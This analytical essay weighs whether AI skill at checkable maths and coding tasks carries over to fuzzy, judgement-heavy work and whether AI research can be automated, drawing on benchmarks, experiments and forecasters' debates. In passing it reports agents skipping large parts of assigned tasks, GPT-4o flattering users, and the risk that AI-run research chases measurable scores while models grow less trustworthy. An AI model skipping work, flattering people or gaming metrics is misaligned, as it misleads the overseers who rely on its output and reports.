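Todd's "couple of years" is at the top of this range. The range is wide partly because the same company work is months behind some software tasks but years behind others. None of these rows covers running a company or choosing a research programme, where the lag could be much longer. The estimates also depend on the fuzzier work continuing to improve at its recent rate or, in the two rows for company tasks, on its time horizon doubling every four months.

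### Is the lag growing?

In spring 2026, Greenblatt suggested why taste and judgement were improving more slowly than general agentic skills. Models may acquire taste mainly through pretraining or through reinforcement learning in the relevant field. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to many fuzzy tasks, so taste in those tasks would depend mainly on pretraining, where Greenblatt guessed that progress was two to three times slower than in AI overall.

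Greenblatt's view that models were improving more slowly at fuzzy tasks was an informed impression rather than a measurement. It drew on attempts to automate safety research, in which the models' poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He also expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026, which could have reduced the difference. Several much stronger models have come out since then.

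Cotra's predictions provide some support for Greenblatt's view. In each of five areas, Cotra chose an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had managed one of the harder tasks, at least in spirit, by producing original mathematics good enough for a top journal. But it wasn't clear whether AI could manage one of the easier tasks, organising a birthday party for about 20 guests. AI was far from being able to plan a wedding for 100, which Cotra attributed to weak reliability and judgement.

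AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's expectations, while progress in logistics was roughly on track. This suggests that the gap between them grew more than Cotra expected, but not that logistics was improving slowly. Cotra also warns that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

Greenblatt did not think the gap between ordinary company work and METR's tasks was growing quickly. But the gap between METR's tasks and the most easily checked software tasks was probably growing quickly, because horizons on that software were growing faster than exponentially. Fuzzy skills can therefore improve at a steady rate and still fall further behind the best checkable skills.

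Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 allow a more direct comparison, because both models took coding tests and fuzzier ones. The last column shows how much the odds of success rose. For AA-Briefcase, the odds are based on the share of requirements the model met.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
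| Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2 |

Models improved faster on one of the fuzzier tests than on coding, and more slowly on the other. The comparison is inexact because the same improvement in a model raises its odds of passing a task more on some benchmarks than on others. A slightly better model can pass many more tasks if they are about equally hard, but its score rises gradually if their difficulty varies widely.

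In July, Wiblin complained that no evaluation could show whether the gap between clean and messy work was growing or shrinking, and called this one of the most important open questions for forecasting AI's effects. We can't settle it by comparing two models released ten weeks apart. The data fit both the possibility that fuzzy skills are keeping pace with coding and Greenblatt's view that the hardest kinds of judgement are improving two or three times more slowly.

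## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones?

Some skill at checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones, at least in small models. Training one only on maths problems usually improves its answers to everyday requests too, but the improvement soon levels off. Training on everyday requests improves those answers much more. The experiments so far use models far smaller than the leading ones, and mostly test single replies rather than long projects. If skills carried over well, AI companies could improve a model's judgement without a good way to score it.

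### Two arguments

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doesn't think this would quickly produce superintelligence. The argument has five steps:

1. AI can't get good at most kinds of work without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't fix this, because for most work the data doesn't exist.
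4. Simulations can't supply the data either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed expects AIs that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at real work.

Todd makes three points on the other side:

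1. Checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods also work on fuzzy tasks but take longer.
2. Models that get better at checkable tasks also get better at less checkable ones.
3. More efficient learning algorithms would speed this up, and finding them is probably a checkable task.

Todd thinks that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many fuzzy tasks, and that better algorithms could arrive in as little as a year.

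Reed makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, because AI companies do this work themselves and can learn from the results. So someone could agree with Reed and still expect a SAR in 2027. The dispute is over how soon TED-AI and superintelligence would follow.

### How an early version of the doubt has fared

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (March 2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". This prediction is harder to score than others in the post.

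| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Models up to GPT-6 bring subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in benchmark scores | Wrong. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days |
| AI probably beats the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Too early. The best score was 40% then, and 94% by September 2026 |
| Agents keep losing their way in complex software | Mostly wrong for easily checked work. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, though every model failed the most complex tasks |
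| Reports of AI innovating by itself turn out to be misleading | Wrong in mathematics. In AI research, METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important work |
| Left to themselves, models pick good ideas no more often than chance | Partly right. Several leading models were close to chance at choosing between research proposals, but models rate philosophical arguments much better than chance |
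| Reinforcement learning doesn't carry over to fuzzy tasks | Unclear. Models have improved at fuzzy tasks, but developers also train them on such tasks directly |

Ruthenis expected rival views to look implausible by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. *A Bear Case* also allowed that its other predictions might also fail if AI solved mathematics. AI has solved a major open problem in mathematics, though not the whole field.

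Ruthenis's clearest errors are about mathematics and software, where work is easy to check. The predictions about judgement have held up better, so those errors are only weak evidence against the doubt that AI's skill will carry over to fuzzy tasks.

### What happens when a model trains only on maths?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small model with the same reinforcement learning method, changing only the prompts and the scoring. One copy worked on 5,000 competition maths problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered 5,000 everyday requests, such as helping a teacher design a science project or finding a cheap hotel in Hong Kong, and a model trained to predict human preferences scored its answers.

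They then tested both copies on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how often each model won, adjusted for length. The last column is the gain from maths divided by the gain from everyday requests.

| Starting model | Before training | After maths | After everyday requests | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
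| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2% | 35.6% | 63.6% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8% | 23.3% | 35.1% | 17% |

Much of the gain in the first two rows may have little to do with judgement. The Qwen models had been pretrained but had not yet learned to behave like assistants. On a second set of requests, the share of the smaller Qwen model's answers that ran until they hit the length limit fell from a quarter to 3% after maths training. Almost any training that rewards finished answers could teach a model to stop before the limit.

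The Llama model could already follow instructions, as leading models can, so its small gain is probably a better guide to what they would gain. But maths training barely improved Llama's maths either, raising its score on one test from 43.6% to 46.8%, so there wasn't much new skill to carry over.

The improvement from maths training also levelled off. The smaller Qwen model won 27% of its comparisons after a third of the training, 30% after two thirds and 30% at the end. The copy that trained on everyday requests won 42%, 45% and 61% at the same points. Another model of the same size, trained by a different team on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, also won only 30%.

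If larger models behave the same way, training on checkable tasks will improve fuzzy skills once and then stop helping. Fuzzy skills would start from a higher level, but they could still fall further behind as companies did more training on mathematics and code.

Skills carried over much better in the opposite direction. Training on everyday requests raised the smaller Qwen model's maths score from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% it reached by training on maths. Only about 4% of the requests involved mathematics or statistics. *Writing-RL* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on long pieces of writing made a model better at answering questions about long documents. Both kinds of training may mainly draw out abilities the models already had from pretraining. Yin and colleagues also suggest that the preference model may reward correct reasoning without having the right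 answer for comparison.

An AI judge can be biased towards the style that a preference model rewards. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave all the models lower scores but ranked them in the same order. It gave the smaller Qwen model 8.9% after training on maths and 21.9% after training on everyday requests.

### When training on maths does harm

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most that had become good at maths hadn't improved much elsewhere. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation, in which the model learned to copy a stronger model's worked solutions. They tried two versions of imitation, so the last column gives a range.

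| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6–69.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7–5.3 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2–66.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 41.4–42.3 |
| Recognising made-up facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3–3.3 |

Imitation made the model much worse at everything except planning. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices much less than imitation did.

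They summarise how well skills carry over with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths)

For the last four tests in the table, the index is about 29 after reinforcement learning. But most of this comes from the test with questions in a conversation, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. Without that test, the index falls to about 5. All five tests have right answers, so the results show that skill at maths can carry over to other subjects, but they provide little evidence about fuzzy tasks.

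Reinforcement learning can also make models worse at fuzzy tasks. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) cites a finding that reasoning models trained this way can be worse at recognising parody than the models they started from. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on everyday requests and then on maths, its win rate on everyday requests fell from 61% to 52%.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared maths-trained reasoning models with models of similar size trained on everyday requests. The maths-trained models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across tests of chat and creative writing. On creative writing, a maths-trained Llama model scored 60, compared with 81 for one trained on requests. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the models also differed in other ways, and some had learned by imitation.

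### Do the usual methods work on fuzzy tasks?

Todd's first point has good support. A method that works on maths can also work on fuzzy tasks, even if the skill itself doesn't carry over. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason at length before answering everyday requests, a method developers had used mostly for maths and code. One Llama model scored 58.7% on AlpacaEval with this reasoning and 45.6% without it, but its creative writing score rose by less than a point.

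Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that models are easier to train on tasks that are easier to check, and that people can make a task easier to check through preparation, such as writing tests for a programming problem. The experiment in *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that some tasks only look uncheckable because models are still bad at them. The earliest models got so little right that even a good automatic check couldn't have scored their work.

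But the usual methods sometimes fail on fuzzy tasks, rather than just taking longer. In *RISE-RL* (2026), ordinary training with rubrics made a small model's creative writing less coherent and worse in style. A modified method improved both, along with the variety of its stories. Developers may therefore need a new method for each kind of fuzzy work, and a judge with systematic errors can still stop progress.

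### Would larger models carry more over?

Skill might carry over more in larger models because they hold more knowledge and are trained on a much wider range of tasks. Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs on the smaller Qwen model took only about three hours on eight chips. The share of the gain that carried over was no larger in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 4-billion one, but the two are too close in size for this to show much about the leading models.

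The models in the experiments also gave single replies without extended reasoning, so the results can't show whether a model that learns to keep a large software project on track also gets better at running a company. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research on training agents uses a single field, typically code or maths, and reports gains only in that field.

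Reed points out that companies still train models one skill at a time. Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI companies, describes an engineer spending a week on a task that fixes a single weakness in a leading model. Patel (2025) made a similar argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, before accepting short timelines. Companies were paying for tasks that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, and Patel argued that this would be pointless if an AI that learned like a person were close.

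This spending shows that skills don't carry over completely, but they may still carry over well. Practising a skill directly can be worth the money even if other training also helps. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on everyday requests produced about twice the win rate of maths training.

Experience with the leading models also suggests partial carry-over. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) writes that AI agents were terrible at maths two years ago and are now, in some senses, superhuman at maths and coding. They can also write a complete research paper from a prompt. Togelius finds these papers fairly solid but boring and badly written, though such work used to be respectable as a doctoral student's first paper. Togelius expects agents to get much better at designing and running research next year, but isn't sure their writing will improve. Companies train these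 models on many kinds of task at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of their research ability came from training on maths and code.

### Is the missing data really out of reach?

Reed says coding has an unusual advantage because the internet is full of both code and writing about code. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. There is no public collection of the steps people take to close investment deals or negotiate with armed groups.

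Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. It is probably too strong, since companies hold private records of a lot of work, including drafts, emails and eventual results. The third step of the argument depends on the difference between having little data and having none. Suppose a model needs 100,000 examples to learn a kind of negotiation and a company can get only 500. An algorithm that learned 200 times as much from each example would close the gap, but no improvement in efficiency would help if the company had no examples.

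Reed gives two reasons why simulations can't fill the gap. First, AIs in a data centre wouldn't know whether their simulated practice was making them better at the real task. Reed notes that even in software, the people who maintain the programs would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how customers will react to a new product, because the customers don't know yet.

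Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is also sceptical of simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator.

These objections are strongest for work that depends on how other people will react, such as politics or marketing. They are weaker where the rules are known, as in chess, or where past events can stand in for future ones, as in Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Even an imperfect simulation is useful if it teaches a model enough to need fewer real examples.

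Even if Reed is right that the data must come from real use, collecting it might not take long. If 1,000 customers each produced one result a month and agreed to share it, a company would have its 500 examples within the first month. Models would still be slow to learn work whose results take five years to appear. One reader replied to Reed that companies could start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, and that models' ability to generalise sometimes improves in sudden steps.

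### Could better learning algorithms close the gap?

An algorithm that learns from fewer examples would help most where data is scarce but not absent. Todd's third point is that AI could find such an algorithm by itself because progress is easy to check. For example, researchers could leave one family of games or one branch of chemistry out of a model's training, then count how many examples the model needs to learn the omitted subject. They could repeat the test with each new algorithm and keep the best.

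Reed doubts that AIs in a data centre could tell which algorithm was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. The test with hidden subjects partly answers this, but only for subjects with right answers. An algorithm that learns new games quickly might not learn good judgement quickly. Todd's third point therefore depends on something like the second, except that an ability to learn has to carry over instead of a particular skill. This kind of transfer seems more likely, since methods such as reasoning at length have already carried over from maths to everyday requests.

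Greenblatt takes a position between Reed's and Todd's. Greenblatt thinks today's models are weak at general reasoning and at learning things unlike their training, but compensate with very broad knowledge and field-specific skills, and that their taste transfers poorly between fields. But Greenblatt expects AIs to surpass people at everything, including general reasoning, between about three months and four years after they fully automate AI research.

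This can look circular, because the automated researchers would have to invent an ability they lack. Greenblatt replies that they could do AI research without being especially good at general reasoning, because they would have trained heavily on that kind of work. They could then try a huge number of improvements to existing methods. Greenblatt's view therefore doesn't require today's skills to carry over, but AI would have to automate research first. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early test results that it can't yet.

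Sutton agrees with Reed about simulation but is optimistic about algorithms. He and Javed founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton calls models' tendency to forget old skills when they learn new ones "totally curable", though he and Javed have an interest in this being true. Even if they succeed, their agents will still need experience to learn from, so a better algorithm could make real-world use more valuable.

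### What do people's abilities prove?

People learn judgement from far less feedback than today's models get. A researcher might finish only a few dozen projects in a career and still develop good judgement. This shows that such learning is physically possible, which counts against any claim that judgement always takes millions of scored attempts. It doesn't show how hard it would be to build a machine that learns the same way, or that AI researchers are close to building one.

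People also start with brains that evolution shaped over a very long time in a varied world, which Reed considers the reason they can learn so flexibly. They get more help than a count of finished projects suggests. Togelius describes a doctorate as an apprenticeship, in which students work with experienced researchers who advise them along the way.

Greenblatt thinks people who had done only hard, varied school projects of about eight hours each would struggle at first with a year-long project but probably succeed in the end. But students who have written only short essays often find their first long paper very difficult, so people seem to need some practice at longer work too, though perhaps much less of it.

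Judging a model's general ability the way we would judge a person's is also risky. People who are brilliant at mathematics usually reason well about other things, partly because nobody has time to memorise every kind of problem. A model can practise far longer and remember far more, so the same maths score is weaker evidence that it reasons well elsewhere.

Human judgement may also be less impressive than it looks. In Baig and colleagues' study, the experienced researchers agreed about proposals barely more often than chance before they discussed them. Either some of them had much better taste than others, or most had learned little because they had received little feedback. In the second case, AI would need less judgement to match a typical researcher, but developers would also have trouble finding people who could teach it to do better.

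## Can AI research be automated without good judgement?

AI can probably take over much of AI research without good judgement, because programs can check a large part of the work. Somebody still has to decide which of the most expensive experiments to run and what counts as a better model, and today's AI is bad at both.

Short forecasts depend on how much AI research requires good judgement. If AI can automate research while it is still weak at fuzzy tasks, the automated researchers can look for ways to fix that weakness, and Mowshowitz expects them to succeed quickly. If research needs good judgement from the start, models will first have to learn it by the slower methods that developers use now.

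Patel began an August 2026 interview with Greenblatt by asking whether AI research is verifiable enough for recursive self-improvement. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel was the sceptic in that conversation. By November, he was arguing that AI research is verifiable enough.

### Which steps can a program check?

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to the training method would make models cheaper to train. The table applies the breakdown from Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research to the steps of such a project.

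| Step | How easy to check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Hard | Its value may become clear only after the project, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have found |
| Designing an experiment | Fairly hard | Reviewers can spot some flaws but often disagree about what would settle the question |
| Writing the code | Easy | A fast version should give the same results as a slow version that people already trust |
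| Running the experiment | Easy | Crashes and stalled jobs show up in the logs |
| Interpreting the results | Fairly hard | Repeating the experiment exposes flukes, but not a wrong explanation |
| Testing at full scale | Easy but expensive | The measurements are clear, but each one takes a large training run |
| Deciding what counts as a better model | Hard | Every score leaves out something that people care about |

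Greenblatt asked which parts of an AI company's research are easy to check and need few new ideas. Writing fast code from a precise specification and building internal tools clearly qualify. Experiments with prompts also qualify if an easy-to-run benchmark can score them. Better programming would also let researchers try designs that are too awkward to build now.

Some of the changes that speed up a full-scale training run also affect what the model learns, and only an expensive run can show by how much. Greenblatt was unsure about building tasks for reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell whether such a task is flawed, and nobody knows how much harm many flawed tasks would do.

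Greenblatt thinks most research at AI companies either takes a lot of resources to check or requires judgement. An AI that excelled only at the remaining work would therefore speed up research only moderately, because the company would still have to wait for the other steps.

The amount of judgement that research needs depends on how it is done. Greenblatt imagines an AI that does easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than today's models at anything else. Greenblatt expects progress would still accelerate enormously, probably through very different methods from today's, such as running huge numbers of tiny experiments.

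### The case from mathematics

Patel changed his mind partly because of how fast AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel attributes the solution to the system's extraordinary persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much weren't making discoveries by connecting ideas.

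The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, accepts that AI is automating proof but thinks other work in mathematics is more important. Calculation once took up about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives, and when computers took it over, mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects something similar with proof, because mathematicians also have to find good questions and open new fields. Probability theory, for example, let people ask questions that nobody could state before.

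Finding good questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond couldn't get through them all before the stars burned out, so being able to recognise an interesting question wouldn't be enough. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without considering most of the others.

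Ord also measures a question's contribution in bits. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the yes/no answer adds only one. This shows how much a good question narrows the search, but bits are a poor measure of effort, since finding the answer can take mathematicians decades.

Ord sees very little evidence either way about whether AI can find good questions. There is no good benchmark for this skill, so developers also lack a reliable reward for training it.

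Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without this ability. He also argues that it matters less in machine learning. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and care about many obscure problems mainly because solving them might lead to new theories. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter. Patel points out that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. Working through a long list of unremarkable ideas would therefore be far more valuable in machine learning than in mathematics.

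This is a good reply about questions but a weaker one about hypotheses. An AI company can keep asking the same question for years, which is whether a change gives a better model for the same money. But Ord compares finding questions in mathematics to finding hypotheses worth testing in science, and there are far too many possible changes to a training program to test them all. The Millennium Prize Problems were a ready-made list of questions that mathematicians had judged important, whereas an AI doing research would have to make its own list of promising changes or get one from people.

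### Could persistence have found the transformer?

Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

To understand a sentence, a model has to pass information between words. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the model has to connect "it" with "trophy". Earlier language models mostly read one word at a time and kept a running summary. Training was slow because each step had to wait for the one before. Information from distant words also tended to fade.

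A technique called attention lets each word draw on the others directly. The model gives every other word a score, s, for how relevant it is, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

If "trophy" scores 3 and "suitcase" scores 1, and we ignore the other words, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The model then takes most of its information about "it" from "trophy". The model can do this for every word at the same time, so training can use many more chips.

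According to Patel, many researchers already knew before 2017 that attention could make training more parallel and carry information further. The transformer dropped word-by-word reading and combined attention with other mostly familiar parts. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would start from the simplest language models and build up to the full design in logical steps, so that the design no longer seems to have "dropped out of the sky".

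An AI could search for such combinations systematically. There are 19,600 ways to choose three techniques from a list of 50. At $100 per test, trying them all would cost about $2 million, which a large company could easily afford. At $100,000 per test, it would cost about $2 billion.

The example makes the search look easier than it was, because we now know which techniques belong on the list. In 2015, attention was one promising idea among many. A good combination can also fail its first test because nobody has adjusted the details yet, and deciding whether to keep trying takes judgement.

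However, a simple score was enough to show that the transformer worked. Patel notes that its inventors were trying to beat the best translation systems, and that the design proved just as useful for predicting text and generating images. Similarly, developers first refined reasoning models on school maths and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other fields. So researchers can sometimes find a general improvement by using a narrow test. But these are two of the field's greatest successes, and they don't show how many changes improved one score and nothing else.

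### Who decides what "better" means?

Cindy Wu thinks Patel skips the hard part, because "climbing a metric involves defining it". On this view, most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that a model can improve on without gaming them. Patel answers this objection at length.

Patel answers with several measures. The most established is the loss on held-out text, which is text that was not used to train the model. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Patel also suggests testing how fast an AI masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

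Loss is precise, and developers have used it to guide pretraining for years, but it is little help in predicting whether a model will flatter its users, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did. The relativity test would be nearly useless for comparing today's learning algorithms, because they would probably all fail. New video games would be better, since scores could show small improvements. Companies would need a steady supply of games, or they might end up with algorithms that are good only at learning games.

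An experiment by Anthropic supports both sides. Nine AI agents worked in parallel on a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. They had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a perfectly supervised strong model. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 80% with perfect supervision, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model gets 75% with the weak model's supervision, the agents have closed 15 of those 20 points, and the score is 75%.

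The agents could propose and test ideas by themselves when they had a score to aim at, as Patel would expect. But Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was becoming the design of evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting, which is close to Wu's point.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* also warns that AI-run research will by default focus on whatever it can measure, which would make any hidden problems with the models worse. A company could then see its scores improve faster while its models became less trustworthy.

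### Does automating the tasks automate the research?

Narayanan thinks people read too much into Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. He says they fail to distinguish between delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each could happen without the next. In September 2026, the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%, and even that level seems to mean full autonomy on a task, not an AI that builds its own successor.

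Narayanan cites software companies as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams that have since reached that point release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. Narayanan expects the same in research, with people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks.

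How much those people would slow things down depends on how much of the work they keep. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeal to Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the steps happen one after another, then:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI makes 100x as fast | Overall speed |
|---|---|
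| 50% | 2x |
| 90% | 9x |
| 99% | 50x |

So research could go nine times as fast even if people remained the bottleneck. Narayanan can be right that there will be no sudden change only if the work between tasks takes up a large share of the total. It might, because that work can grow. A researcher who used to judge one result a week may now have 50 to judge.

The software precedent is also less informative about research inside an AI company. A new feature helps only if customers want it and learn to use it, but a company can adopt a cheaper training method as soon as tests show it works.

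Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will have increasingly similar ideas. He welcomes the human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control. OpenAI agrees that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. If companies keep people in the process for this reason, research will be slower than the technology allows.

### What happened when agents got a real research question?

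AI agents have already beaten human experts at some research tasks that a program can score, such as optimising small language models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that no program can score. Narayanan is a co-author of the study, which is part of the CRUX project.

The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at good approaches, then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference. Ordinary anonymous review would have been less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

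Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and separate credits for chips on which to run experiments. It could use the internet, start helper agents and get AI reviews of its drafts.

| | Personas project | Tables project |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How are the characters that language models adopt structured, and how can people control them? | How can a model for tables of data detect that the data has changed in kind? |
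| Overall grade | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Early exploration | Planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | Gave up on all six approaches within 14 hours |
| Running budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty chip setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. This surprised the team's collaborators, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

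The agents tested those ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and moved on to duller ones. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Neither agent started again from scratch, though both had time and money left.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human graders. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

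If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

A different model and different software didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the tables project and found a more realistic dataset, but again contributed nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

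Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team is openly sceptical of imminent superintelligence, though it recruited collaborators with other views and released much of the evidence. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so we don't know how well a person would have done. Stronger models have come out since. The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were much better at engineering than at research judgement, but it is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2027.

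A conference paper is also a strange target for an AI company, because reviewers want something original and interesting, while a company would be happy with a dull change that cut training costs by 2%. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make rapid progress on efficiency, because it is easy to measure, but they don't expect this to lead to explosive progress. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models very different in nature. The AI Futures Project gives efficiency more weight, because in its model even dull efficiency improvements produce more capable AI.

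### When can volume replace taste?

Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects with Claude Opus 4.5, as the post for Redwood Research describes. At first, the agents skipped large parts of their tasks, which he mostly fixed with better instructions and better software for coordinating them. Poor judgement then became the biggest obstacle. The agents made bad choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't. He often made up for this by having them do a project much more thoroughly, though much of the extra work had little value.

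This way, they completed parts of fairly straightforward projects that would have taken a person a day to a few weeks. Greenblatt expected that AI would soon be able to do many weeks of well-specified safety research, and thought the same was probably true of other AI research that doesn't need expensive experiments.

The table shows why the expense matters. It gives the average cost of finding one idea that works, assuming that one in ten of an expert's ideas works but only one in 100 of an AI's. In the last row, a cheap test first screens the ideas, letting through 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

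| How they test ideas | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 test settles the matter | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Only a $1 million test settles it | $10 million | $100 million |
| A $1,000 test screens ideas for the $1 million test | $2.1 million | $13.5 million |

The AI's poor taste adds $90,000 to the cost of each discovery when tests are cheap and $90 million when they are expensive. A company might gladly pay the smaller amount to get discoveries sooner. Screening removes most of the larger cost, but only if results from small experiments carry over to large ones. Chips are also limited, so a company may be unable to buy the extra tests at any price.

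Poor taste also makes results harder to trust. Suppose a test always detects a good idea but wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. If ten of the expert's 100 ideas are good, those ten pass along with four or five bad ones, so 69% of the apparent successes are real. If only one of the AI's 100 ideas is good, it passes along with about five bad ones, so only 17% are real. Repeating the test on every idea that passed raises the AI's figure to about 80% if the errors are independent, which is easy to do when tests need few resources.

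More copies of the same AI may not produce many more ideas, either. If they all think alike, as Narayanan fears, the thousandth copy will mostly repeat what the others have suggested. Anthropic started each of its nine agents in a different research direction, which is one way to reduce such repetition.

Greenblatt sees no substitute for research taste when experiments are expensive, because learning more than the best human experts from the same resources is more or less a matter of taste. In spring 2026, he thought AI was at least several years from matching those experts at the rate it was improving. Training this skill directly is difficult because companies can't afford to let a model practise on experiments as large as those it will later run, though practice on smaller ones might carry over.

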